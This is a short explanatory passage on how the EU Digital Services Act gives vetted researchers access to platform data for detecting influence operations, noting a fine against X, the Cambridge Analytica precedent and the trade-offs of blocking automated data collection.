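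Platforms hold the evidence that outsiders need to find fake accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risk of manipulation each year and to give approved researchers access to data. The Regulatory Review notes that no American law requires this. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Propagandists can avoid this scrutiny by moving to private groups or to platforms with fewer than 45 million monthly EU users, where the access rules don't apply.

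Researchers' access to platform data helps them detect an influence operation after its messages appear, but would not reveal a firm that only reads posts. Access can also enable the profiling it is meant to expose, since the data behind Cambridge Analytica's personality profiles came from an academic's app. The Digital Services Act therefore requires approved researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. Platforms could prevent more of the copying by blocking automated collection, but this would also shut out journalists and scholars without formal approval, and a government could still have a few hundred employees read the posts one by one.
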